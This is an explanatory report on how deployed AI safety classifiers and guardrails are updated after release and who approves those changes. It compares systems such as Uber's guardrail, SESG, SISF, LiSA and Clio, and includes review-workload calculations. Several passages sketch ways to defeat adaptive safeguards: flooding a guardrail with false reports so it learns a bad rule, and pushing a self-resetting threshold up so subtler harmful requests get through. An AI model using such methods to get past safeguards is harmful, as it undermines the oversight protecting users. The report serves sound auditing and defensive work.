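# Human-supervised and unsupervised adaptation in deployed AI safety systems

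## What it means for a safeguard to adapt after deployment

Companies that offer AI models to the public rarely rely on training alone to prevent harm. They also use safeguards, which are systems that prevent, detect or limit harm while people use the model. Many safeguards are guardrails, which screen a model's inputs, outputs or actions and allow or block each one. An input guardrail checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output guardrail checks the answer before it reaches the user.

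Several safeguards usually run at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists those used with Claude. Classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories such as "malware request" or "harmless", run during the conversation. A separate tool compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with those of known child abuse material in a database. Misuse monitors summarize many interactions so that staff can find patterns that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign.

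Suppose a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud was trained on the scams its developers knew, mostly fake bank alerts and fake invoices. A user then asks the model for friendly profiles and welcome messages for a nonexistent dating agency, as a first step in taking money from whoever answers. The filter lets the request through because the wording looks nothing like a fake bank alert. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which OpenAI banned a network of accounts that used AI to pose as a dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, partly through hand-written prompts and partly through an automated chatbot.

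Adaptation here means any change after deployment in how a safeguard responds to the same input. For example, a filter has adapted if it blocks a request that it allowed a month earlier. A frozen safeguard is one whose behaviour stays fixed between releases.

### The steps of an update

An update to the scam filter would go through roughly seven steps: observe traffic, notice a failure, label it, write a change, test it, release it, and undo it if it does damage. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes all of them for a guardrail that Uber runs around its customer-facing AI agents.

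Observation is mostly record-keeping. For every interaction, Uber logs the guardrail's decision and the policy version that produced it, so engineers can later trace a bad decision to a particular version.

Noticing a failure is harder, because a change in the figures does not necessarily mean the safeguard has made an error. A jump in blocked requests could come from an attack, a new product feature or a faulty rule. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. But Leong created most of the shifts by feeding harmful prompts into a previously benign stream, and he cautions that the result measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic like that of a real product, false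 alarms rose 5.4-fold unless he recalibrated the alarm. The dating-agency requests might not trigger such an alarm, since the filter gives them the same low scores as harmless text. Often, someone outside the company has to report a failure. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces one investigation to a lead from WhatsApp.

Someone must then decide whether the suspicious cases are errors. At Uber, a stronger AI model labels each case first, without access to the guardrail's decision. People settle the cases where the two disagree and check a sample of those where the two agree, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes that both models make.

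Uber bases the change on one part of the labelled errors and keeps the rest for testing. The new version must pass release tests, which set fixed thresholds for clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic. After a human review, it enters "shadow mode", in which it judges real traffic but blocks nothing. Then it takes over a limited part of the traffic. If results worsen, engineers restore the earlier version, a step known as rollback. Rollback stops further errors, but it cannot recall a scam message that has already gone out.

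### The parts that can change

An update alters some part of the safeguard, and the choice of part affects how well people can check the change beforehand and reverse it afterwards.

A classifier's weights are the numbers that training sets. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why a reviewer learns little from looking at them. Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples without showing it the written policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the policy. No line in the resulting file corresponds to "block fake dating agencies", and a change of policy means retraining. People can judge new weights only by testing them. Engineers can undo an update by reloading the old file, but they lose everything else the classifier learned in the same round of training. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) notes that full retraining is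 expensive and that training on each new threat in turn can weaken detection of the old ones. It proposes a separate small classifier for each threat, with a router that picks the right one.

Thresholds are simpler. Most classifiers produce a score, and the guardrail blocks anything that scores above the threshold. The threshold is a single number, so anyone can read it and restore the old value. Lowering it catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate choice of this kind, a "safety margin" in which the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 block requests that are probably benign.

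Rules are explicit conditions, such as a list of banned web addresses or image hashes. A reviewer can read each rule and delete it without touching the others. But a rule covers only the cases its writer thought of.

Policy text consists of instructions in ordinary language, which a language model reads along with each item it judges. Both gpt-oss-safeguard and Uber's guardrail work this way. Developers change the safeguard by editing the text and reverse the change by restoring the previous text. The effect of an edit can be hard to predict, even when the policy is easy to read. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden topics to a well-tuned list of permitted ones, the guardrail caught slightly more bad requests but blocked 8.2% of legitimate messages, up from 3.6%. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reads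 the policy, and that reading a policy for every item takes time and computing power.

Memory is what a safeguard stores and uses later: past cases, lessons, or entries for particular policies. A person can read and delete an entry stored as text, but not one stored as a string of numbers. *PolicyMem* (2026) tests a guardrail that adds new policies as extra memory slots. After the last of several additions, detection scores for the four earlier sets of policies had fallen by only 1.6% on average. The new slots were worse at identifying which policy an item had broken until the developers supplied about 50 examples for each.

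A safeguard can adapt without any change to its model weights. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent rewrites the files that hold another agent's prompt, memory, skills and permissions, and the file that explains how to interpret the guard model's verdicts. The first agent is instructed not to change the guard model itself. A reviewer who checked only the guard model would find no change, even though the system as a whole now behaves differently.

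Other updates change several parts in sequence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in which staff rewrote the classifier's written rules, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In the company's own tests, the updated system handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content but publishes no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it misses more of that content than the old one did.

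### Human-supervised and unsupervised adaptation

A person or a program can carry out any of the seven steps, but human-supervised and unsupervised adaptation differ in who controls the change. In human-supervised adaptation, no change takes effect until a person has judged the evidence for it, the change itself, or both. In unsupervised adaptation, changes take effect without a person's decision. An approval point is a step at which an update stops and waits for a person. Uber's guardrail has one before every activation, and Pal and colleagues write that the signals that start an update "never modify an active policy automatically".

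These terms are easy to confuse with their machine learning counterparts, where "supervised" and "unsupervised" describe the training data. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled examples. Neither term refers to who approved the result. If the scam filter retrains every night on labels from another AI model and goes live automatically in the morning, it uses supervised learning, but the adaptation is unsupervised. Now suppose a program groups unlabelled conversations, and an analyst spots a strange group of dating-agency requests and approves a new rule. This adaptation is human-supervised, even though the program used unsupervised learning.

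### Why a frozen safeguard falls behind

Most guardrails stay fixed between releases, like the large models they protect. This is the simplest way to keep them predictable, but it also lets them become outdated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which presents a self-updating guardrail called SESG, explains that attackers find forms of attack that a fixed guardrail never learned, and that new kinds of harm fall outside its categories. OpenAI observes, for example, that organised scam groups rarely keep to one type of scam. Legitimate use changes too. When a company gives its AI agent a new function, an old guardrail may refuse requests that the function was meant to handle.

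The model beneath the safeguard can also change. Some classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally, rather than on the text itself. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained such a classifier to recognise toxic comments, froze it, and then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a dashboard that tracked confidence would have shown little sign of the problem.

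The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may shift embeddings differently from artificial noise. Their noise is also larger than its stated magnitude suggests. In its random form, a magnitude of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length. Still, the failure they describe is plausible enough to justify a new test with labelled examples whenever the underlying model changes.

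### A self-harm detector in real use

Some safeguards already need updating on the day they are deployed. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, an IBM study from the industry track of the computational linguistics conference NAACL, Zhang and Ren (2025) built a detector for text about self-harm from 40,000 Reddit posts. They used posts from a forum on suicide as harmful examples and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless ones. On the 10% of posts held out for testing, the detector caught 96% of the harmful cases, and 98% of its flags were correct.

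Zhang and Ren then applied the detector to 20,000 entries from internal logs of prompts to language models and the models' replies. Five people had labelled the logs independently, and the study used only entries on which all five agreed. The detector now caught 36% of the harmful entries, and 30% of the entries it flagged were harmful. Zhang and Ren give only rates, but these are consistent with 89 harmful entries among the 20,000, and the counts below are calculated on that basis. The second column is for a retrained version of the detector.

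| Log entries | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful, flagged | 32 | 83 |
| Harmful, missed | 57 | 6 |
| Harmless, flagged | 74 | 18 |
| Harmless, passed | 19,837 | 19,893 |
| **Recall** | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| **Precision** | 30.2% | 82.2% |
| **False positive rate** | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| **F1 score** | 32.8 | 87.4 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard catches, here 32 of 89. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 32 of 106. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard wrongly flags, 74 of 19,911. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The study reports an F1 score of 16.42 for the original detector on the logs, which is inconsistent with its own precision and recall figures. For deliberate attacks,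 developers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts in which harmful output reaches the user. This rate can be low even when a filter's recall is poor, because the model may refuse on its own.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. The original detector scored 99.35% while missing almost two thirds of the harmful entries, and a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 99.56%.

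Precision also needs careful interpretation when harm is rare. About half of the Reddit test posts were harmful, but fewer than one in 200 log entries were. Had the detector kept its Reddit recall and false positive rate, it would have raised about 350 false alarms in the logs for 85 correct flags, a precision of roughly 20%. The rarity of harm could therefore account for the drop in precision from 98% to 30%, so the evidence that the detector had become worse is its lower recall. By Zhang and Ren's own figures, missed cases were a more serious problem than the false refusals they stress as the reason such guardrails become almost unusable.

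To find the cause, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and reran the original detector. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false positive rate barely changed. They take this as evidence that machine-written text differs from human text in ways that mislead the detector. That is probably part of the cause, but in the one missed case they print, the paraphrase also left out the writer's remarks about feeling alone.

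For the retrained version, annotators picked out the false alarms among the log entries that the detector had flagged. Zhang and Ren removed duplicates and added a selection of these entries to the training data as a third, "neutral" class. This is human-supervised adaptation because people judged the evidence before the detector changed. The improvement is large, but Zhang and Ren do not state whether they kept the entries used for retraining out of the test, and any overlap would exaggerate the fall in false alarms. They also do not explain why adding only harmless examples raised recall from 36% to 93%.

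Zhang and Ren compare training data with data from real use and call the mismatch "data drift", a term that usually means change over time. Labelled samples from real use showed that the detector missed most of what it was meant to catch. An alarm that checked the logs for week-to-week change might not have gone off.

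## How to tell who controls a change

Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector is easy to classify, because annotators checked its false alarms before anyone retrained it. Commercial systems tend to be harder. A single update can depend on users, staff, several AI models and a numerical test, while the company sums up the whole arrangement in one word, such as "adaptive". Five questions help to take the update apart:

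1. Who decides that something was a failure? This could be a user who reports a wrongful block, an analyst, or an AI model that grades the safeguard's decisions.
2. Who supplies the correct label? The person who reports a failure does not always settle the answer. A customer may complain about a blocked message, and an analyst may then decide that the filter was right to block it.
3. Who writes the change? Writing includes producing new training data, as well as drafting a rule, moving a threshold or adding an entry to memory.
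4. Who approves the change before it takes effect? An approver counts only if the update waits for the decision.
5. Who can undo the change, and how fast? The clock starts when the change begins to do damage, so it includes the time someone needs to notice.

Each answer should be a role, a named model or a fixed rule, since nobody can check an answer like "the system". The answers may differ between parts of one safeguard. A company might retrain its classifier only after a manager signs off, yet let a list of banned web addresses update every hour. Classifying each kind of change is therefore safer than classifying a whole product.

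Adaptation is human-supervised if a person approves the change before it takes effect. Approving the evidence instead is enough only if a person judges both the failure and its correct label, and the update cannot start without that judgement. It does not matter who writes the change, since a person can approve a rule that a model wrote. Being able to undo a change is not enough, because the change has already taken effect by the time someone undoes it.

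### Approving the evidence and approving the change

The evidence for an update is the set of cases the safeguard got wrong and their correct labels. The change is what the safeguard will do differently as a result. A person can approve either one without seeing the other.

Suppose analysts correctly confirm that a batch of dating-agency requests came from a scam. A model then writes a rule that blocks every request for a dating profile, and the rule goes live without anyone reviewing it. The filter now refuses people who want help with their own profiles.

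Conversely, a scammer could send dozens of false reports that a legitimate dating service is a fraud, and a model could respond by writing a rule that blocks the service's name. A manager who reads only the rule could approve it because it is short, specific and easy to reverse.

In SESG, the self-updating guardrail from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, people approve the evidence for a change but apparently not the change itself. SESG runs at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company whose blue team, the staff who defend its products against attack, confirms each new threat. The team then prepares a description, at least 30 examples and a written boundary between harmful and harmless requests. For gambling, the boundary separates coaching someone to bet from analysing gambling or discouraging it. AI models use this material to generate about 4,000 training examples and check the labels,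 and the retrained guardrail goes live only if it passes a numerical test. People work for about two hours of each 16-to-24-hour round.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* argues for retaining the human step because it keeps the evidence clean and makes the system hard to poison. This is a good reason where outsiders try to plant false examples, but it does not cover mistakes the models make later, when they turn 30 examples into 4,000. For those mistakes, Sangfor relies mainly on automated checks.

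Uber's guardrail has both kinds of approval, since people settle the disputed labels and someone reviews each new policy before activation.

### Reviewing cases and reviewing updates

A company may employ many reviewers but have nobody who reviews updates. For example, a moderator who handles appeals against a scam filter might read a blocked message, decide it was harmless and release it. That night, a program might add her verdict to 10,000 others, retrain the filter and deploy it. She judged only the message, and she may not even know that her verdict became training data.

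A useful test is whether the reviewer could have stopped the update by rejecting it. If the moderator had decided differently, one label would have changed, but the retraining would still have gone ahead. At Sangfor, by contrast, no round of retraining begins if the blue team rejects a suspected threat.

Staff can review a case carefully without updating a safeguard. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude. It groups similar conversations and summarizes each group for analysts. The paper, *Clio* (2024), describes a large group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. Removing an account does not change the classifiers, so a new account that sent the same request would get the same response.

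Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its classifiers. The classifiers had, for instance, missed some translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs. *Clio* presents such findings as a way to improve the classifiers, but its main text does not explain who writes or approves the improvements. The strict procedure for reviewing accounts does not show that classifier updates are controlled as strictly.

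### Four systems compared

In two other systems, people have less control. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) presents SISF, a framework in which one AI model checks every answer that gets past the existing rules. It blocks any answer it finds harmful, and a second model writes a rule against similar requests. The software activates the rule at once, and an operator can switch the rule off later.

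*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from users' reports of its mistakes. A model turns the reports into broad policies, which the guardrail uses only after enough reports support them. The guardrail also has "local rules" for situations where similar cases have opposite labels. Kim and colleagues tested LiSA only in simulation, with benchmark answers in place of real users' reports.

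| Question | SISF | SESG | LiSA | Clio (as a source of classifier updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that something was a failure? | An AI model | The blue team | Users | Analysts, from patterns that software finds |
| Who supplies the correct label? | The same AI model | The blue team sets the boundary; models apply it | Users | An AI model, in the published study |
| Who writes the change? | A second AI model | AI models write the data; software retrains the guardrail | An AI model writes broad policies; a fixed procedure writes local rules | Not stated |
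| Who approves it before it takes effect? | Nobody; software checks the format | A numerical test, and possibly a "release review" | Nobody; a statistical threshold screens broad policies only | Not stated |
| Who can undo it, and how fast? | An operator, one rule at a time; no deadline for review | Sangfor, by restoring the last version; no time given | No manual undo described; later reports can weaken a policy | Not stated |
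| Classification | Unsupervised | Human-supervised, through the evidence | Unsupervised | Cannot be classified without knowing who approves the change |

The table classes LiSA as unsupervised, even though every change begins with a report from a person. LiSA uses the report as evidence without anyone judging whether it is true, and the user who reports an error can neither see nor stop the resulting policy.

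The automated checks in the table examine very different things. SISF's check covers only the form of a rule, so a rule that is far too broad passes if all its fields are valid. If a rule fails the check, the software still makes a change, substituting a rule that blocks only close matches to the original request.

A broad policy in LiSA must pass an evidence threshold, which takes about five reports in its favour if there are none against it. The threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because LiSA processes each day's reports as one group and credits a new policy with every report in the group that has the same corrected label, whatever its subject. Five reports on five different subjects, all corrected to "refuse", could be enough to put a policy into use after the next daily refresh. The threshold doesn't apply to local rules, and two similar cases with opposite labels are enough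 to create one.

SESG's test is the most demanding of the three. The retrained guardrail must reach an F1 score of 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may fall by no more than 5 points. Someone at Sangfor chose these thresholds in advance but did not decide whether a particular version should go live. However, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* mentions in passing that new threats must "clear release review", without explaining who conducts it. If a person does, and can refuse, SESG has human approval of both the evidence and the change.

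The row on undoing changes also doesn't show how the systems differ in practice. In SISF, switching off one rule leaves the others in place. Sangfor has to return to an earlier version of the whole guardrail, which removes the protection added in the latest round. LiSA stores its policies as text, so an operator could delete a bad one. But LiSA rebuilds its broad policies from stored material at each refresh, so the deleted policy could return the next day unless the operator also removed the drafts and reports it was built from.

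### Why the developers' own labels do not settle the matter

The terms developers use for their systems usually describe one step of an update, but readers can easily think they describe the whole update.

Slater writes that SISF's rules are "immediately deployed without human intervention or model retraining", but also calls the operator's dashboard "human-in-the-loop". Both descriptions are fair, because rules take effect without a person's approval, but a person can see them and switch them off. Slater counts this as an advantage, writing that the dashboard provides "quality review without creating a deployment bottleneck". An approval step deliberately delays deployment, so removing it also removes human control over changes before they take effect.

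The term "self-evolving" misleads in the other direction by suggesting that SESG changes without human control. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* credits SESG with "autonomously closing 14 of 15 new threat scenarios", but the paper's appendix states that "human judgment gates every round". Similarly, Pal and colleagues write that a feedback mechanism in Uber's guardrail "continuously refines its functional and security boundaries", although each new policy waits for human review.

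Anthropic's public announcement of Clio (2024) describes the tool's four processing steps as "powered entirely by Claude, not by human analysts". The steps extract details from conversations, group them, describe the groups and arrange them for browsing. They do not include deciding what to do about the results. Anthropic also states that it did not use Clio's outputs for automated enforcement at the time.

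### Hard cases

Some changes are difficult to classify even with full information about the system.

SESG, for example, recalibrates one of its own thresholds. To find kinds of harm that nobody has named yet, it gives each conversation a novelty score, which is the conversation's average distance from the ten most similar training examples. The software sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training examples' own scores. It groups the conversations that score higher, and a group reaches the blue team once it has at least 30 members. Each update changes the training data, so the software then calculates a new threshold. This is meant to stop SESG from reporting a threat it has already learned, but a conversation that would have counted as novel in April may not count as novel in June.

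This counts as adaptation, even though nobody chose the new number. But the number changes only when the training data change, and in SESG they change only after the blue team has confirmed a threat. It is reasonable to treat the recalibration as part of that human-supervised update, as long as someone checks what the monitor has stopped reporting.

The answer would be different for a filter that reset its threshold every night to the level that would have blocked the highest-scoring 1% of the previous day's traffic. This would be unsupervised adaptation, even if a committee had approved the formula, because the traffic would determine each new threshold without human review. An attacker could send thousands of blatant requests on Monday to push the threshold up, then get subtler requests through on Tuesday.

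Changes in memory can be harder to spot than a new threshold. Kim and colleagues describe LiSA as improving "a fixed base guardrail", but that guardrail reads stored policies before it decides, and the policies can change every day. A reviewer who compared only the policies' wording could miss a change, because LiSA also stores how many reports support or contradict each policy. As those counts change, a policy can cross the threshold for use without any change to its text.

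Policy text that people write needs the same scrutiny. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that read a policy with each conversation, pairs each of its 1,000 conversations with three different policies. The model has to find every rule that the conversation breaks, so the right answer depends on the policy as well as the conversation. For safeguards like these, an assessor should ask the five questions about the model's weights and about anything the model reads before it decides.

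A safeguard can change even if its operator does nothing. SISF relies on OpenAI's models to judge answers and write rules, and Slater acknowledges that the behaviour of such external services may change without notice. The supplier then controls the change, and the operator may learn of it only from the results.

The last difficulty is approval by default, where a change goes ahead unless somebody objects. SISF is an extreme form, because the rule is active before anyone can object. A milder form would announce each change and wait 24 hours before applying it. Neither has an approval point. Silence could mean that a reviewer read the change and agreed with it, or that the reviewer never read it.

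An operator's silence is even harder to interpret when there are many changes. In Slater's tests, SISF wrote an average of 240 rules while it processed 520 harmful requests. At one minute per rule, an operator would need four hours to read them all. Approval by default may still be sensible during an attack, when a delay could do more harm than a bad rule. A company that uses it could make each emergency rule expire after a day unless someone confirms it. The rule would count as unsupervised until it was confirmed.

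### Records that an outsider should ask for

An auditor or customer who wants to check a company's classification should begin with the complete log of changes to weights, thresholds, rules, policy text and memory over a fixed period, such as three months. For each change, the log should record who or what wrote it, who approved it, and the exact times of approval and activation. If the company claims human approval, every approval should come before the matching activation. Hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart suggest that a script gave them, or that a person clicked through without reading.

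The log should include rejected updates. It is worth asking for an example of a change that the reviewer sent back, though a reviewer who has never refused one may have received only good proposals. The outsider also needs a list of the people and programs permitted to change the live safeguard. If the program that writes the rules can also activate them, the system does not enforce approval, and a software fault or a hurried engineer can bypass it.

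To check who controls the evidence, the outsider should pick several updates at random and ask for the cases behind each one and the source of every label. SESG's evidence packages would be a good basis for this. LiSA keeps the identifiers of the reports behind each policy, so the outsider could trace each policy back to them. Where an AI model supplied the labels, the company should show how often people checked those labels and how often they disagreed with them.

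A record of an actual rollback or a recent drill is better evidence than a written procedure that a company can undo a change. The record should show when the bad change took effect, when someone noticed and when the earlier behaviour returned, because a company that can restore an old version in two minutes may still take a week to notice the problem.

Finally, the outsider can test whether the log is complete by having the company run a fixed set of requests through the safeguard on two dates a few weeks apart. Some AI models give varying answers to the same request, so each request needs several runs on both dates. If the answers differ between the dates by more than this normal variation and the log shows no change, something the log doesn't cover, such as a memory file or a supplier's model, is altering the safeguard.

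## Updating a safeguard through human review

When people supervise an update, software first ranks or groups the signs that the safeguard may be wrong. Reviewers then read a selection and correct the labels before anyone retrains the classifier or rewrites its rules. Choosing what to review is the hard part, because people can read only a tiny fraction of what a popular AI product handles.

The signs come from inside and outside the company. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in account activity, compares its own records with published threat reports, and watches channels where attackers may operate, such as hacker forums. It also accepts user reports by email and, according to the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, runs a bounty programme for people who find weaknesses in its classifiers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists a similar mix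 of classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and user reports.

To help decide which reports need attention first, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to score each reported jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) on four points: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, the company promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The scheme was still a draft, and it suits reports that arrive one at a time better than ordinary classifier errors, which arrive in the thousands.

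### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would look good in most test reports. On an average day it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
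| **Total** | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the flags are right. At three minutes each, reviewers need about 547 hours to read them all, or a seven-hour day for 78 people. If the company pays for 400 hours a day, reviewers clear 8,000 flags and leave 2,940. After 30 days the queue holds 88,200 flags, and a new one waits about 11 days. Reviewers with a long queue are also tempted to approve cases without reading them properly.

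Three minutes may be too little for the review OpenAI describes, in which trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. On its moderation page, OpenAI says only that the team "may review flagged content". It does not publish the share of flags it reads, and at volumes like those in the example, reading every flag would be a very different operation from reading some of them.

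The 50 missed conversations are harder to find than the false alarms. They are among 989,060 unflagged conversations, so a random check of 1,000 finds 0.05 of them on average. A team that spent 50 hours on such a check every day would find one miss about every 20 days. A check that finds no misses is also weak evidence that the classifier works. If the classifier missed all 1,000 harmful conversations, a check of 1,000 unflagged conversations would find only about one on average, and more than a third of such checks would find none.

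A better classifier would solve much of this. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, it would raise 1,949 flags a day, about half of them correct, and reviewers could read them all in 97 hours of work. But engineers need labelled examples of the current classifier's mistakes to build a better one, and the reviewers who could label them are busy with the queue. The company has to get more from each hour of review, either by grouping similar conversations or by choosing more carefully which ones people read.

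### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic published its grouping tool, Clio, in December 2024. Clio begins by extracting "facets", or attributes of a conversation. Software can count some of these directly, such as the number of turns, while a language model writes others, such as a short summary of the user's request. For the dating-agency scam, the summary might be "write welcome messages for a dating agency".

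Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres. Summaries of two scammers' requests could end up in the same cluster even if the requests are worded differently.

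Next, a model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. A large dataset can produce thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio combines them into broader groups, and those into broader ones still. Analysts start with a few dozen headings and open the ones that interest them. They can also view the clusters as a map and colour it by another facet, for example to see where the model refused most often.

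*Clio* puts the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At those 2024 prices, the service in the example could process a day's traffic for about $490, much less than it would pay for 547 hours of reading.

Anthropic tested Clio's steps separately and then together. People checked samples of real conversations and clusters, and Anthropic also tested whether Clio could recover the topics of artificial conversations that Claude had written.

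| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Summary matches the conversation | 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Conversation belongs in its cluster | 5,904 assignments | 97% |
| Title of a broader group fits its contents | 183 groups | 97% |
| Topic recovered, ordinary subjects | 19,476 artificial conversations | 94% |
| Topic recovered, harmful subjects | 19,488 artificial conversations | 84% |

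The last figure, which is the lowest, matters most for a safeguard. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations. In both topic tests, Claude models also sorted text that a Claude model wrote, and real users' conversations may be harder to summarize. The checks on real conversations are more convincing, though they covered only 200 summaries. Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, which is preferable for safety work.

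Clusters are most useful against repeated abuse. Besides the search-engine accounts described earlier, Clio found a large group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated each group before removing the accounts. According to *Clio*, several of these schemes used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

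The same property limits what Clio can find. If 40 of the 50 daily misses in the example came from one scam, they might form a visible cluster within a few days, but 50 unrelated misses would go unnoticed in 50 different clusters. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

Grouping flags could also shorten the review queue. Groups of 100 would turn the 10,940 flags into about 109 groups, and reading ten conversations from each would take 55 hours. This works only if harmful and harmless flags mostly fall into different groups. A reviewer who clears a group of CVs after reading ten of them might also clear a fraudulent one among the other ninety. Reading a sample is reasonable for finding out why a filter raises false alarms, but riskier for deciding what to do about each conversation.

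### Finding errors in both directions

To look for mistakes in its classifiers, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each of 500,000 conversations a "concern score" from 1 to 5. It then compared the average score in each cluster of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line. Clusters that departed from this pattern were worth investigating, because a high score with few flags suggested missed harm and a low score with many flags suggested false alarms.

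The false alarms included programming questions related to security, requests for help choosing profile pictures, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. *Clio* plausibly suggests that CVs were wrongly flagged because they contain many personal details, which also appear in attempts to track or target someone. Such a finding helps an engineer more than a single complaint does, because it suggests what the next training set should contain.

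By contrast, the classifiers flagged 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes and 60% of a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content. These percentages do not measure recall, because a cluster can contain harmless requests.

For this comparison, Anthropic treated the concern score as the truth. It based this on a test in which people scored 200 conversations. The rank correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. That agreement is strong enough for deciding which clusters to read first, but not for settling whether a particular conversation broke the rules. Anthropic's classifiers are also Claude models, so the two measures may miss the same kinds of harm. If they do, the affected cluster gets a low score and few flags, and an analyst has no reason to open it. Reviewers can reduce this risk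 by also reading some clusters where the two measures agree, as Uber's reviewers do with individual cases.

Staff can also narrow Clio's search before reading any clusters. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude first picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio grouped only those. Staff read the cluster descriptions, ran Clio again on some of the suspicious clusters, and opened a limited number of conversations. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid. After releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Anthropic used Clio in a similar way and refined its safety measures based on the results.

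### Choosing which examples people label

Clusters show analysts where a safeguard may be failing, but retraining a classifier requires individually labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI chose such examples for the classifier behind its moderation service. OpenAI used a form of active learning, in which the current version of a model helps select the data for the next version.

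The problem was that harmful content was rare. In a sample of real prompts, 0.04% concerned self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. An annotator who labelled prompts at random would have to read almost 6,000, on average, to find one hateful threat.

OpenAI first drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and had the latest classifier score every item. It then selected items for labelling in three ways at once:

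- Random selection kept part of the training data representative of real traffic.
- High-score selection took items above a set score in each category, which were likely to be harmful.
- Uncertainty selection took items with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier could hardly choose between the two labels.

Finally, the software reweighted the combined selection so that the largest sources of traffic did not dominate it. Each group's weight was proportional to the square root of its number of samples, so a group with 100 times as many samples as another got only 10 times the weight.

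Markov and colleagues compared this method with purely random selection. Both versions of the classifier began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 items of real traffic, the selection method chose about 2,000 of them for labelling, and the team retrained the classifier on the enlarged set. The table converts the published percentages into how many harmful examples people would find in one batch of 2,000.

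| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any harmful category | 69 | 809 | 12-fold |
| Hateful content | 3 | 62 | 18-fold |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 | 21-fold |
| Hateful threats | Fewer than 1 | 13 | 22-fold |

For the same amount of labelling, the classifier was therefore trained on many more harmful examples, and its scores on a separate set of real traffic improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues claim up to a tenfold improvement for rare categories. That figure may be unreliable, because the separate set held about 5,500 items and, if OpenAI drew them at random, only about five cases of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. The number of harmful examples found is stronger evidence that the method saves reviewers' time.

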